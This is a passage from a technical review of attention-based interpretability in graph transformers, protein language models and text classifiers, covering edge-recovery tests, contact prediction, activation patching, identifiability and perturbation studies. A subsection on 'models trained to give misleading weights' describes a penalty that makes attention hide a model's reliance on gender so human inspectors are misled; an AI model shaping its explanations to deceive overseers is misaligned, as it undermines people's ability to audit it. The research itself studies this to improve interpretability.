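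The researchers tested four models. FT-Transformer is a standard transformer that treats each column as a token. T2G-Former adapts the transformer to learn a graph of relations between columns, and FiGNN and INCE are graph networks that start with every pair of columns connected. None received the true graph. For all but INCE, which has its own rule for extracting a graph, the researchers averaged the attention maps over test rows, layers and heads, removed the diagonal, and divided each row of the resulting map by its largest remaining entry. They then used the AUROC to measure how well the resulting values separate true edges from other pairs, where 0.5 is chance level. The baseline was BDgraph, a statistical method designed to find such graphs. The table gives the mean AUROC with 4,000 training rows.

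| | Normal 1 | Normal 2 | Normal 3 | Nonlinear 1 | Nonlinear 2 | Nonlinear 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| T2G-Former | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| FiGNN | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| INCE | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| BDgraph | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Dubbeldam and colleagues conclude that the models' edge recovery is close to random and that nobody should use the learned interactions as explanations. Edge recovery did not improve with more data, even with 100,000 rows on two of the tables.

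The average score is about 0.5, but some results differ from it consistently. FT-Transformer scored 0.71 to 0.75 on the first nonlinear table at every training size, better than BDgraph, and 0.37 to 0.39 on the second. The spread between runs was small, so these differences are systematic, but they may not mean that the model learned the interactions. If all columns attend mainly to the same two or three columns, the score will be high when those columns happen to have many edges in the planted graph and low when they have few. With only 45 pairs of columns and one graph per table, this effect is hard to distinguish from learned interactions.

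The method may explain FiGNN's low scores. FiGNN's map does not include the target, the column to be predicted, so the researchers filled in zeros for it. Every true edge of the target then ranks last, which lowers the score whenever the target has more true edges than the average column.

Dividing each row by its largest entry can also amplify noise. Suppose one column's attention weights are 0.96 on itself and 0.01 and 0.03 on two others, while another column's are 0.10 on itself and 0.30 and 0.60 on two others. Removing the diagonal and rescaling each row changes the first row's remaining weights to 0.33 and 1 and the second's to 0.50 and 1, so the 0.03 now counts as much as the 0.60.

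A more basic objection is that the score mostly tests relations between input columns, since only 9 of the 45 pairs involve the target. A model trained to predict the target has little need to represent those relations, because once the target's neighbours in the reference graph are known, the other columns add nothing to the prediction. Dubbeldam and colleagues make the related point that the training loss rewards accurate predictions, not an accurate graph. Scoring only the target's row would come closer to testing relations that matter to the task.

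The models predicted well. On the first normal table with 4,000 rows, FT-Transformer explained 79.8 per cent of the variation in the target and BDgraph explained 79.9 per cent. BDgraph's graph was nearly perfect, while FT-Transformer's map had an AUROC of 0.49. To predict this well, FT-Transformer must have used the right columns in some form, even though its averaged map does not show them.

### Imposing the true structure

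Dubbeldam and colleagues also trained each model with a mask that allowed only the true edges. The gains were mostly small, and largest with little data. The biggest effects are in the first nonlinear table, whose values are R², the share of the variation in the target that the model explains.

| | 1,000 rows, all pairs | 1,000 rows, true edges | 4,000 rows, all pairs | 4,000 rows, true edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
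| FT-Transformer | 0.685 | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| T2G-Former | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.722 |
| INCE | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.720 |
| FiGNN | 0.686 | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

FiGNN showed no consistent gain from the mask on any table. It combines all columns at the end to make its prediction, whereas the other three models read the prediction from a node that represents the target. When the researchers changed T2G-Former to predict the way FiGNN does, it also benefited less from the mask.

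Dubbeldam and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that failing to learn the graph lowers accuracy, but the experiment supports a somewhat weaker claim. The mask identifies the columns that border the target, information the model would otherwise have to learn from the data, so one would expect any correct hint to help with 1,000 rows. With 4,000 rows, FT-Transformer without the mask was nearly as accurate as the masked model, although its attention map matched the planted graph no better than it had with 1,000 rows.

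They acknowledged that averaging over layers and heads may obscure some signals, but saw no strong evidence that another method would change the conclusion. They did not report scores for individual heads. In studies of proteins that did examine individual heads, the choice of heads made a large difference.

### Residue contacts in protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Residues far apart along the chain can end up next to each other, and such pairs are called contacts. A protein language model is a transformer that learns to fill in missing residues from the rest of the chain. It uses global attention and receives no information about the folded shape, so any match between its attention and the contacts must come from the sequences.

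*BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) examined five such models and found heads whose attention aligns strongly with contacts, mainly in the deepest layers. The paper suggests that residues in contact constrain each other chemically, so one helps predict the other.

In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into a method for predicting contacts. Their main model, ESM-1b, has 660 heads. They made each head's map symmetric and corrected each entry by subtracting a background value based on its row and column. This correction weakens columns that receive attention from all positions. Such columns could fill the edge allowance in El and colleagues' test. They then fitted a logistic regression on 20 proteins of known structure to weight the heads.

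The language model was trained without structures, but the regression that selected 102 of its 660 heads required them. Rao and colleagues tested the result on 14,842 other proteins. For a protein with *L* residues, they took the *L* highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart in the sequence, which excludes the band beside the diagonal, and counted how many were real contacts. The baseline was Gremlin, which fits a statistical model to sequences related to each protein.

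| | Correct among the top *L* long-range pairs |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 29.3% |
| Mean of the 5 best heads | 35.0% |
| Mean of the 10 best heads | 38.5% |
| Regression on 1 protein | 39.2% |
| Regression on 20 proteins | 41.1% |
| Gremlin, same sequence data | 31.3% |
| Gremlin, larger sequence data | 39.3% |

The regression has too few examples to learn from scratch how proteins fold, and a single head comes close to Gremlin on the same data. Rao and colleagues also replaced the known structures with Gremlin's own predictions when choosing heads, and still got 39.9 per cent. With only one known structure, the result depended on which protein they picked. The standard deviation over 100 repetitions was 8.9 points, compared with 0.3 points for 20 proteins.

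Their results also indicate that the pattern was learned and not simply produced by the architecture. Contact precision rose steadily during training as the model got better at predicting missing residues, and a smaller 6-layer model of the same family reached only 13.2 per cent. If the attention mechanism itself produced the pattern, precision would not depend so closely on what the model had learned.

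Averaging all 660 heads would summarize this model poorly. One head has a strong positive correlation with contacts between residues 3 to 5 positions apart, but a strong negative one with long-range contacts. Another 104 heads correlate with contacts in only one of the four distance ranges that Rao and colleagues considered.

Later work confirms that the choice of heads matters. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, ranked heads on just 10 proteins of known structure and took the plain mean of the best ones. An ablation showed that the gain came from selecting the heads rather than averaging them. With 50 labelled proteins, a fitted regression did no better than the plain mean.

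Thorstenson compared this mean with the Categorical Jacobian, which replaces each residue in turn with each of the 19 alternatives and measures how the model's predictions change at every other position. This takes about 19*L* runs of the model for a protein of *L* residues, while the attention maps need one. The selected heads of ESM-2, a successor of ESM-1b, were 9 points more precise than the Jacobian on 29 proteins that were released after the model's training data and had no close relatives in it.

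Both methods recover contacts, but they measure different things. The Categorical Jacobian shows that changing one residue affects the prediction at another, while the attention result shows that certain heads put weight on such pairs. Together they make it plausible that these heads mediate the effect, but confirming this would require intervening on the heads.

Precision for both methods was 30 to 36 points lower on the 29 newer proteins than on a standard benchmark. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper limit on how much overlap with the training data contributed to earlier results, since the newer proteins may also be harder. The signal disappeared in the two models tested that read a sequence in only one direction.

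The protein work suggests choosing graph-transformer heads on some graphs and testing them on others. In a model with 32 maps, one will often resemble the expected structure by chance, so showing only that map proves little. If the same head also matches the structure in graphs that weren't used to choose it, chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Circuits in a tokenized graph transformer

Even a head that reliably matches a known structure may not affect the output. Activation patching tests this by copying part of the model's internal state from one input to another. A researcher runs the model on graph A, where two nodes are four hops apart, say, and on graph B, where an extra edge makes them two hops apart. The researcher then runs B again, but replaces the output of one head with the output that head had on A. If the predicted distance moves from two towards four, the head carries information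 that the prediction depends on. The size of the effect is

$$\frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_B}{y_A - y_B},$$

where *y* is the model's output. The ratio is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the answer for A completely.

Patching a head's output replaces both its attention weights and its value vectors. Testing the attention map alone requires copying only the weights and keeping the value vectors from B. A small effect is also ambiguous because other heads may carry the same information.

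*Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* (Shin, Jeong and Han, 2026) combines patching with linear probing and inspection of attention maps. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity, such as the number of neighbours, from a model's representations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, while patching tests whether the output depends on it.

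Their model is a transformer that receives a graph as a sequence of tokens, one for each node and each edge. Its input includes the edges, unlike that of El and colleagues' unbiased models. Because edges have their own tokens, an attention map has rows and columns for edges as well as nodes, and a node may get information about its neighbour through an edge token. Comparing only the node-to-node part of the map with the adjacency matrix could miss this route.

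In one of the three tasks studied, counting a node's neighbours, the relevant information appears in the early layers, and the model uses it directly. In another, predicting the shortest-path distance between nodes, patching indicated that early layers supply the local connections, a single head then passes them on, and later layers refine an estimate of the distance.

*Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* reports that the model decides whether a node belongs to a ring by gathering evidence about nodes that are not in one, rather than by detecting cycles. Someone who compared its attention maps only with the rings might have found a poor match and concluded that attention played no part in the solution. A known structure is a good reference only if the model uses it, and a model can answer correctly without doing so.

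The single head in the distance task shows how hard it can be to say what a head does, even with causal evidence. One abstract of the work describes the head as copying the adjacency structure, and another describes it as resembling the selection of a breadth-first search tree, which contains a shortest route from a starting node to every other node. Both structures consist of edges of the graph, so their maps overlap. Telling them apart would require testing whether the head still gives weight to edges that lie on no shortest route from the starting node, using graphs with many such edges.

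Shin, Jeong and Han also found that shuffling the node order during training made the heads more specialised. With a fixed order, the heads had only weakly defined roles. A poor match between a head and a known structure may therefore reflect how the graphs were presented in training as well as what the architecture can learn.

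## Whether a large attention weight means a large influence

The case for reading an attention map as an explanation is that attention weights, by definition, scale the value vectors that nodes pass on. But a larger weight means a larger contribution only if the value vectors are of similar size. Even then, the map shows which nodes the model's output depends on only if each value vector represents the node it comes from and later parts of the model use what they receive.

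Researchers in language processing have disputed these assumptions since 2019. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the dispute concerns simple text classifiers with a single attention step, so the results may not carry over to transformers.

### Value vectors of different sizes

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) measures a contribution by the length of the weighted vector,

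$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert ,$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector that node *j* passes on and the double bars stand for length. The paper calls this norm-based analysis. Suppose a node attends to two others:

| | Attention weight | Vector passed on | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0.8 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Node 2 | 0.2 | (0, 5) | 5 | 1.0 |

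Node 1 has four times the weight of node 2, but node 2 contributes 2.5 times as much. The attention map would look the same if the two vectors had equal lengths. (Nodes that attract attention from all others can be an extreme case of this, which comes up later.)

Norm-based analysis corrects for size but ignores direction. The node in the example receives (0.4, 1.0). If later layers use only the first of these numbers, the output depends on node 1 alone, and the norms point to the wrong node. One remedy is to compute the gradient *g* of the output with respect to the received vector and score each node by

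$$\alpha_{ij}\; g\cdot f(x_j).$$

With *g* equal to (1, 0), the scores are 0.4 for node 1 and 0 for node 2. At least for small changes, each score combines the attention weight, the vector it scales, and how the rest of the model uses the result.

### Representations that mix their inputs

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether ranking a text's words by attention weight gives the same order as ranking them by two other measures of importance. The first was the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The second was the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. Most of their models used a BiLSTM, a network that processes a text in both directions and carries information from word to word, followed by one attention step.

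The table gives the mean Kendall correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The middle column comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention step.

| | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, separate words | Deletion, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
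| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary order can lower a rank correlation. But this noise should also affect the correlation between gradients and deletion, which was higher than the correlation of either with attention on nearly every data set, by over 0.2 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who dispute most of the paper's other arguments, found this one convincing.

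The first two columns suggest that the main problem is what the weights refer to. In a BiLSTM, the representation at the position of "waste" can contain information from the whole review, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on the word itself. When each word keeps its own representation, attention agrees much better with the gradients. This explanation fits Abnar and Zuidema's finding that first-layer weights ranked words nearly as well as the full rollout.

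Message passing mixes information between nodes, much as a BiLSTM mixes information between words. We should therefore expect attention weights to be more informative about individual nodes when the attention layer receives raw node features, as in SGFormer, than when it comes after several graph layers, as in GraphTrans. Jain and Wallace's experiments make this likely but don't test it on graphs.

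### Erasing weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention weights correctly rank the representations entering the attention step by influence, whatever those representations contain. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the rest of the model.

A short calculation shows what this measures. If *o* is the original weighted sum, erasing node *j* changes it by

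$$o' - o = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - v_j).$$

The effect of erasing a value vector $v_j$ depends on its attention weight and on how far $v_j$ lies from the average of the row. If mixing has made all the value vectors alike, erasing even a heavily weighted one changes little. The same would happen in a graph model with over-smoothing.

Serrano and Smith used four data sets, one of questions sorted by topic and three of reviews sorted by rating. Their main model attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They erased the sentence with the largest weight and, separately, a random one. In 84 to 90 per cent of the test texts, neither erasure changed the predicted class. In 8 to 12 per cent, only erasing the top sentence changed it, and it was rare for only the random erasure to do so. The largest weight is therefore a better guide to influence than chance, but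 removing it usually doesn't change the prediction. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since a question about sport often contains several sentences that each reveal the topic.

They also erased items in ranked order until the predicted class changed, which should take fewer erasures with a better ranking. Ranking by attention usually did better than a random order. Ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight did better than ranking by attention, although it ignores how large the weights are. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes words before attention), the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Multiplying the gradient by the weight, which gives the directional score described above, often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

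The encoder made a large difference here too. Among models that attend directly to words, those with recurrent encoders often required removing a large fraction of the items, sometimes out of hundreds. Those with encoders that mix only two words on either side required removing far fewer. With no encoder, the number fell sharply again, and attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance. They tested only the final attention layer of text classifiers and leave open whether self-attention in transformers behaves differently.

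### Different weights with the same result

Even if every value vector stands for its own node, different rows of attention weights may produce the same result. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed that when the input is longer than the dimension of the attention head, the attention weights are not identifiable, meaning that the head's output does not determine them.

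The argument needs only a count of equations. Write a node's weights as a row *α* with *N* entries, and stack the *N* value vectors as rows of a matrix *V* with $d_v$ columns. The head's output for that node is *αV*. Adding a row *δ* to the weights preserves both the output and the sum of 1 if

$$\delta V = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0 .$$

These are $d_v + 1$ linear equations in *N* unknowns, so they have at least $N - d_v - 1$ independent solutions. Since softmax weights are all positive, adding a small enough multiple of a solution to the weights keeps them positive. So if *N* is greater than $d_v + 1$, infinitely many rows of valid weights give the same output.

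If three nodes have one-dimensional value vectors 0, 1 and 2, the attention rows (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) both give an output of 1, even though the middle node has the largest weight in the first row and the smallest in the second.

On graphs, the result depends on how many nodes each node attends to:

| | Weights per row | Dimension of value vectors | Independent ways to change the row |
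|---|---|---|---|
| Global attention, Cora | 2,708 | 128 | at least 2,579 |
| Global attention, molecule of 30 atoms | 30 | 16 | at least 13 |
| Global attention, molecule of 30 atoms | 30 | 128 | generally 0 |
| GAT node with four neighbours | 5 | 128 | generally 0 |

By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of vectors in 128 dimensions is also a weighted average of at most 129 of them. For every row of a global attention map on Cora, some other row therefore produces the same output while giving zero weight to at least 2,579 of the 2,708 papers. The GAT node's weights normally can't change without changing its output, because five value vectors in 128 dimensions normally admit only *δ* = 0. But if two of a node's neighbours have identical value vectors, as two hydrogen atoms on the same carbon might, the model can shift weight between them without affecting the output.

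Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of each row that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the three-node example, both rows reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4), so the answer is unique, but the weights sum to 0.6 and can no longer be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) avoids this drawback with a different projection, called efficient attention, which keeps the weights a probability distribution.

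### Whether the model could produce the alternatives

The derivation treats the weights as free numbers, but a transformer computes them from queries and keys (the vectors $W_Q h_i$ and $W_K h_j$). *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) bases its reply on this difference and argues that the size of the key vectors strongly affects whether the weights are identifiable.

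With the keys fixed, a node's whole row of attention weights depends only on its query, which has as many entries as a key. Keeping the node's output unchanged imposes $d_v$ equations, one for each entry of a value vector. If keys and value vectors both have 128 dimensions, the query's 128 entries must satisfy 128 equations, so generally no other row close to the original gives the same output. Changing the learned matrices would give more freedom, but all nodes share them. The paper suggests shortening the keys, or lengthening the value vectors and adding the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them.

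This reply limits which other maps the model could have produced, but later layers still receive only *αV*, and a very different row could give them exactly the same *αV*. However, these alternative rows require many weights to change together. Raising a single weight and shrinking the others in proportion changes the output, unless that node's value vector already equals *αV*. Non-uniqueness therefore weakens the case for reading a row as the only possible account of the output, but it doesn't make individual weights irrelevant.

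### The search for alternative explanations

Jain and Wallace tested whether the attention weights of trained models can change without much effect on the predictions. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often small even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the alternative weights highlight "was", yet the model gives a score of 0.01 with either. Jain and Wallace argue that a heat map highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is therefore misleading.

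The diabetes task was an exception. When a model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes are decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that no model produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may provide *an* explanation, even if not the only one. It is also unsurprising that many different weights give the same output in a classifier with two classes. An average film review has 179 words, and a linear output layer reduces the weighted sum of their representations to one score. Keeping that score fixed and the weights summing to 1 imposes two constraints, which leaves 177 independent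 ways to change the weights.

In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests. The simplest replaces learned attention with uniform weights and retrains the model. On two news data sets this barely changed the F1 score, which fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both data sets from the later tests.

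Another test used eight models trained from different random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary with the starting point alone. On short film-review sentences (SST), the weights were surprisingly stable. They varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for that class less impressive.

In the remaining tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial model to match the original model's predictions on all texts, but with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They also fed fixed attention weights from various sources to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. The table gives the F1 scores.

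| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Same model, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversarial model | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, original model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
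| Simple network, adversarial model's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On IMDb, the adversarial model predicts as well as the original with very different attention, so a real model can produce an alternative map. Its weights are nevertheless poor guides for the simple network, which does better with uniform weights. The likely reason is that the adversarial model's LSTM carries information from the telling words to the positions it attends to, and the simple network can't do this. (The comparison is less clean for diabetes, where the adversarial model itself predicts worse than the original.)

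The original model's weights help the simple network on every data set, which is good evidence that they identify useful words. This evidence is closer to showing structure recovery than faithfulness, because the test measures how useful the weights are to a second network rather than what the original model depends on. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution when using attention to find a single faithful account of a model.

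### Models trained to give misleading weights

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, agree that weights no model produces would mislead nobody. They therefore trained models whose own weights mislead. For each task they listed words that the model should appear to ignore, and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$-\lambda \log(1 - m),$$

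where *m* is the total attention on the listed words and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In one task, the model has to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, and the listed words indicate gender. In another, it has to identify gender from pronouns. The last task in the table adds an irrelevant sentence to a film review, and the listed words are the review itself. All penalised models here use a *λ* of 0.1.

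| Task and network | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention on the words | Penalised accuracy | Penalised attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, separate words | 93.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| Physicians, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Gender, separate words | 66.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 3.4% |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
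| Reviews, separate words | 48.9% | 70.7% | 48.4% | 67.9% | 36.4% |
| Reviews, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |

In the gender task, both networks must still use the pronouns, since accuracy without them is only about 65 per cent. The BiLSTM can copy the information to neighbouring words before the attention step. The other network cannot, and Pruthi and colleagues found that such models tend to lengthen the vectors of the listed words instead. Those vectors would have to be about 29 times as long to contribute as much with 3.4 per cent of the attention as they did with 99.2 per cent. Norm-based analysis would detect this lengthening but not the BiLSTM's copying.

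The manipulation has limits. On the reviews, hiding the attention lowers the BiLSTM's accuracy by 16 points, and a stronger penalty reduces the other network's accuracy to chance. The listed words make up 45.5 per cent of the text in that task, compared with 6.5 to 7.6 per cent in the two gender tasks, so there may be too much information to move.

Pruthi and colleagues also showed the manipulated maps to people, who concluded that heavily biased models didn't use gender. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so these results don't imply that ordinary maps mislead. But they show that low attention to an input doesn't prove the model isn't using it. In a hybrid graph model, the input could also affect the output through the message-passing branch, which the attention map doesn't cover.

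### Constant attention in graph models

Veličković and colleagues ran a direct counterpart of the uniform-weights test on graphs, comparing learned attention with constant attention, and the learned weights did better on protein graphs. Learned weights should matter less on Cora, where GAT weights are nearly uniform. In pretrained language models, Hassid and colleagues replaced attention computed from the input with constant matrices and still obtained competitive results, according to *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures* (Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues, 2023).

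Training a new model with constant attention tests whether the task requires learned attention weights, while substituting constant weights into a trained model tests whether that model relies on the weights it learned. A model may depend heavily on learned attention for a task that another model solves without it, so equal accuracy after retraining is weak evidence against a particular map. It does remove one common argument for the map, that the model could not have done so well without learning where to attend.

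Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, studied attention in pooling, where it scores the nodes of a graph as the network condenses it. They found that learned attention can be extremely powerful in graph networks, but only when it is close to optimal. This is hard to achieve because training is sensitive to the initial parameters, especially when the correct attention isn't available as a training signal. According to Neumeier and colleagues, the effect of this attention under typical conditions was negligible. When attention did work well, it made the networks more robust to larger and noisier graphs.

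### Graphs with known relevance

Neumeier and colleagues tested GATv2 on artificial graphs for which they knew the correct attention. Each graph has a centre node connected to two outer nodes, and every node holds one number. The model has to find the more relevant outer node and output the difference between that node's number and the centre's. An outer node's relevance is the sine of this difference.

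In the easier version, the numbers lie between 0 and π/2, so the node with the larger number is always the relevant one. GATv2 gave the correct node the largest weight every time, but that weight was often modest, whereas correct attention would be 1 on that node and 0 elsewhere. In the harder version, the numbers go up to π, relevance rises and then falls as the difference grows, and the model has to take the centre's number into account. GATv2 gave the correct node the largest weight in 49.7 per cent of cases, about the same as choosing between the two outer nodes at random.

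The failure comes from training. Under a condition common in small graphs, the gradient for the matrix that transforms the attending node is zero, so training never adjusts that matrix. GATv2 can then end up ranking neighbours without regard to the attending node, the limitation Brody and colleagues designed it to remove. Neumeier and colleagues gave the attending node its own transformation and replaced LeakyReLU with a smoother function. These changes raised the share of correct choices to 98.2 per cent and cut the mean error from 0.135 to 0.018.

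These experiments compare attention with what is relevant to the task, which may differ from what the model uses. In the harder version, GATv2 also predicted poorly, so its misplaced weights may accurately reflect a model that had learned the wrong thing. The easier version shows more about how to read an attention map, because the weights were in the right order but had the wrong sizes.

### Stability under added edges

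Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, raise another concern, that small changes to a graph can change both a model's attention and its predictions. They selected a few nodes at random and attached extra edges and neighbours to them. Their remedy, Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation (FGAI), trains replacement attention weights to meet four conditions:

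- The most heavily weighted neighbours are largely the same as in the original attention.
- They remain the same when a small disturbance changes the weights.
- The predictions stay close to the original model's.
- The predictions also withstand small disturbances to the weights.

The table gives F1 scores before and after the change to the graph. Amazon Photo is a network of products, and Coauthor CS is a network of researchers.

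| | Amazon Photo, before | Amazon Photo, after | Coauthor CS, before | Coauthor CS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| GATv2 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Graph transformer | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GAT with FGAI | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

FGAI makes the predictions much more robust, but it is less clear whether it makes attention more faithful, because stability and faithfulness are different properties. When the GAT's score falls from 0.82 to 0.24, the model is behaving differently, so a faithful map should change too. The condition that ties the new weights to the original ones also assumes that the original weights rank neighbours correctly, which is the point in dispute.

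Hu and colleagues did test this by intervention. They removed up to half of the edges, starting with either the largest or the smallest attention weights, and counted how many correct predictions stayed correct. On unaltered graphs, removing the heavily weighted edges first changed more correct predictions to wrong ones for every method. But if they ranked all edges of the graph together, as their description suggests, uniform attention could also pass this test. As with the Gini coefficient, the reason is that uniform weights are larger where a node has fewer neighbours. Removing the largest weights first would therefore cut off nodes with few neighbours, while removing the smallest first would only thin out large neighbourhoods. Ranking edges separately for each node would avoid this.

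On the altered graphs, removing the edges with the smallest attention weights improved the predictions of GAT and GATv2, so these edges had been making the predictions worse despite their small weights. FGAI did not show this effect.

### Perturbation checks

Some researchers now test graph attention on each model before using it as an explanation. In *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models*, Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze (2023) examined a model that estimates a vehicle's movement by matching points between two laser scans. They ranked object classes by average attention, and poles and pavements were usually at the top. They then masked classes and measured the changes in the attention distribution and in the error of the estimate. For single classes, the two changes were strongly correlated.

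This model is a favourable case for treating attention weights as a measure of influence, because its last layer uses them directly to align the two scans, with little further computation before the output. The single-class tests covered only the three classes with the most attention. A full erasure test would also mask classes with little attention.

Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation*, using a model that recognises places in a simulated office from nearby objects. The model has two message-passing layers and a GATv2 layer. They ranked nodes with four methods, then measured how much the model's output changed when they removed the top-ranked nodes and how much of the output was preserved when they kept only those nodes. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input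 to the real one, came first. Attention came second when they selected only a small share of nodes, ahead of plain gradients and a sampling method based on Shapley values.

Attention also gave the same ranking of object classes in all three runs, with couches first and computers last. Removing each class in turn likewise showed that couches and bins were important and computers were not, but the two rankings differed in the middle. Both rankings adjust for how common a class is, and the office has 35 computers and 11 couches, so some of this agreement may come from the adjustment.

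These studies and GATT, whose scores predicted the effects of edges well for the original GAT, provide evidence that attention can be informative in graph models. In each case, the evidence comes from the intervention and applies to the model and way of combining weights that the researchers tested.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The disagreement has narrowed since 2019. Bissessur and colleagues accept attention as an explanation once changes in it have been shown to track performance. Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, say that attention's validity as an explanation is contested and that it should be treated with care, yet they build it into a graph layer intended to be interpretable. They use a single head and static attention because a single ranking of nodes for the whole graph is easier to read. This simplifies the map by restricting what the model can compute.

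*The elephant in the interpretability room* asked in 2020 why anyone should use attention to find important inputs when saliency methods exist for that purpose. The results of Bissessur and colleagues partly answer this question for one model, where attention did better than plain gradients but worse than integrated gradients. Attention weights are also a convenient place to start because most models compute them anyway.

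Much of the work on transformers has moved from interpreting attention weights to intervening on heads. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by removing heads, either setting a head's output to zero or replacing it with its average over a data set. They report that the heads with the largest average weights were not necessarily the most important in these tests, and that models could often do without most of their heads.

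Setting a removed head's output to zero may put the model in a state that never occurred in training, which is the reason for using an average instead. As with activation patching, a small effect doesn't establish that the head is unimportant, because another head may perform the same function.

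## Nodes that every other node attends to

Global attention maps often have vertical stripes, columns that are bright in almost every row. A stripe means that nearly all nodes, wherever they are in the graph, attend to the same node. The softmax allows this because only the rows have to sum to 1. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, a column can sum to anything from just above 0 to just under 1,000.

El and colleagues suggest that the model uses the nodes in these columns as points of comparison. Work on language and vision models suggests nearly the opposite, that a node attracts attention because it contributes almost nothing.

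### Reference nodes

El and colleagues found stripes in the thresholded maps of their unbiased global models on all seven networks. They hypothesise that the model classifies each page or paper by comparing it with reference nodes, the nodes whose columns form the stripes. As support, they mention that graph transformers benefit from virtual nodes (artificial nodes joined to every real one) and register tokens (extra blank tokens in the input).

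A stripe can help the model compare nodes only if its brightness varies from row to row. If all nodes give the same weights to the same reference nodes, they all receive the same vector, which doesn't help distinguish them. Suppose that two reference nodes have the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A node that gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.2 receives (0.6, 0.2), while a node that swaps the weights receives (0.2, 0.6), and later layers can use the difference. But a threshold of 0.1 turns all four weights into edges, so a thresholded map can't show whether the weights vary.

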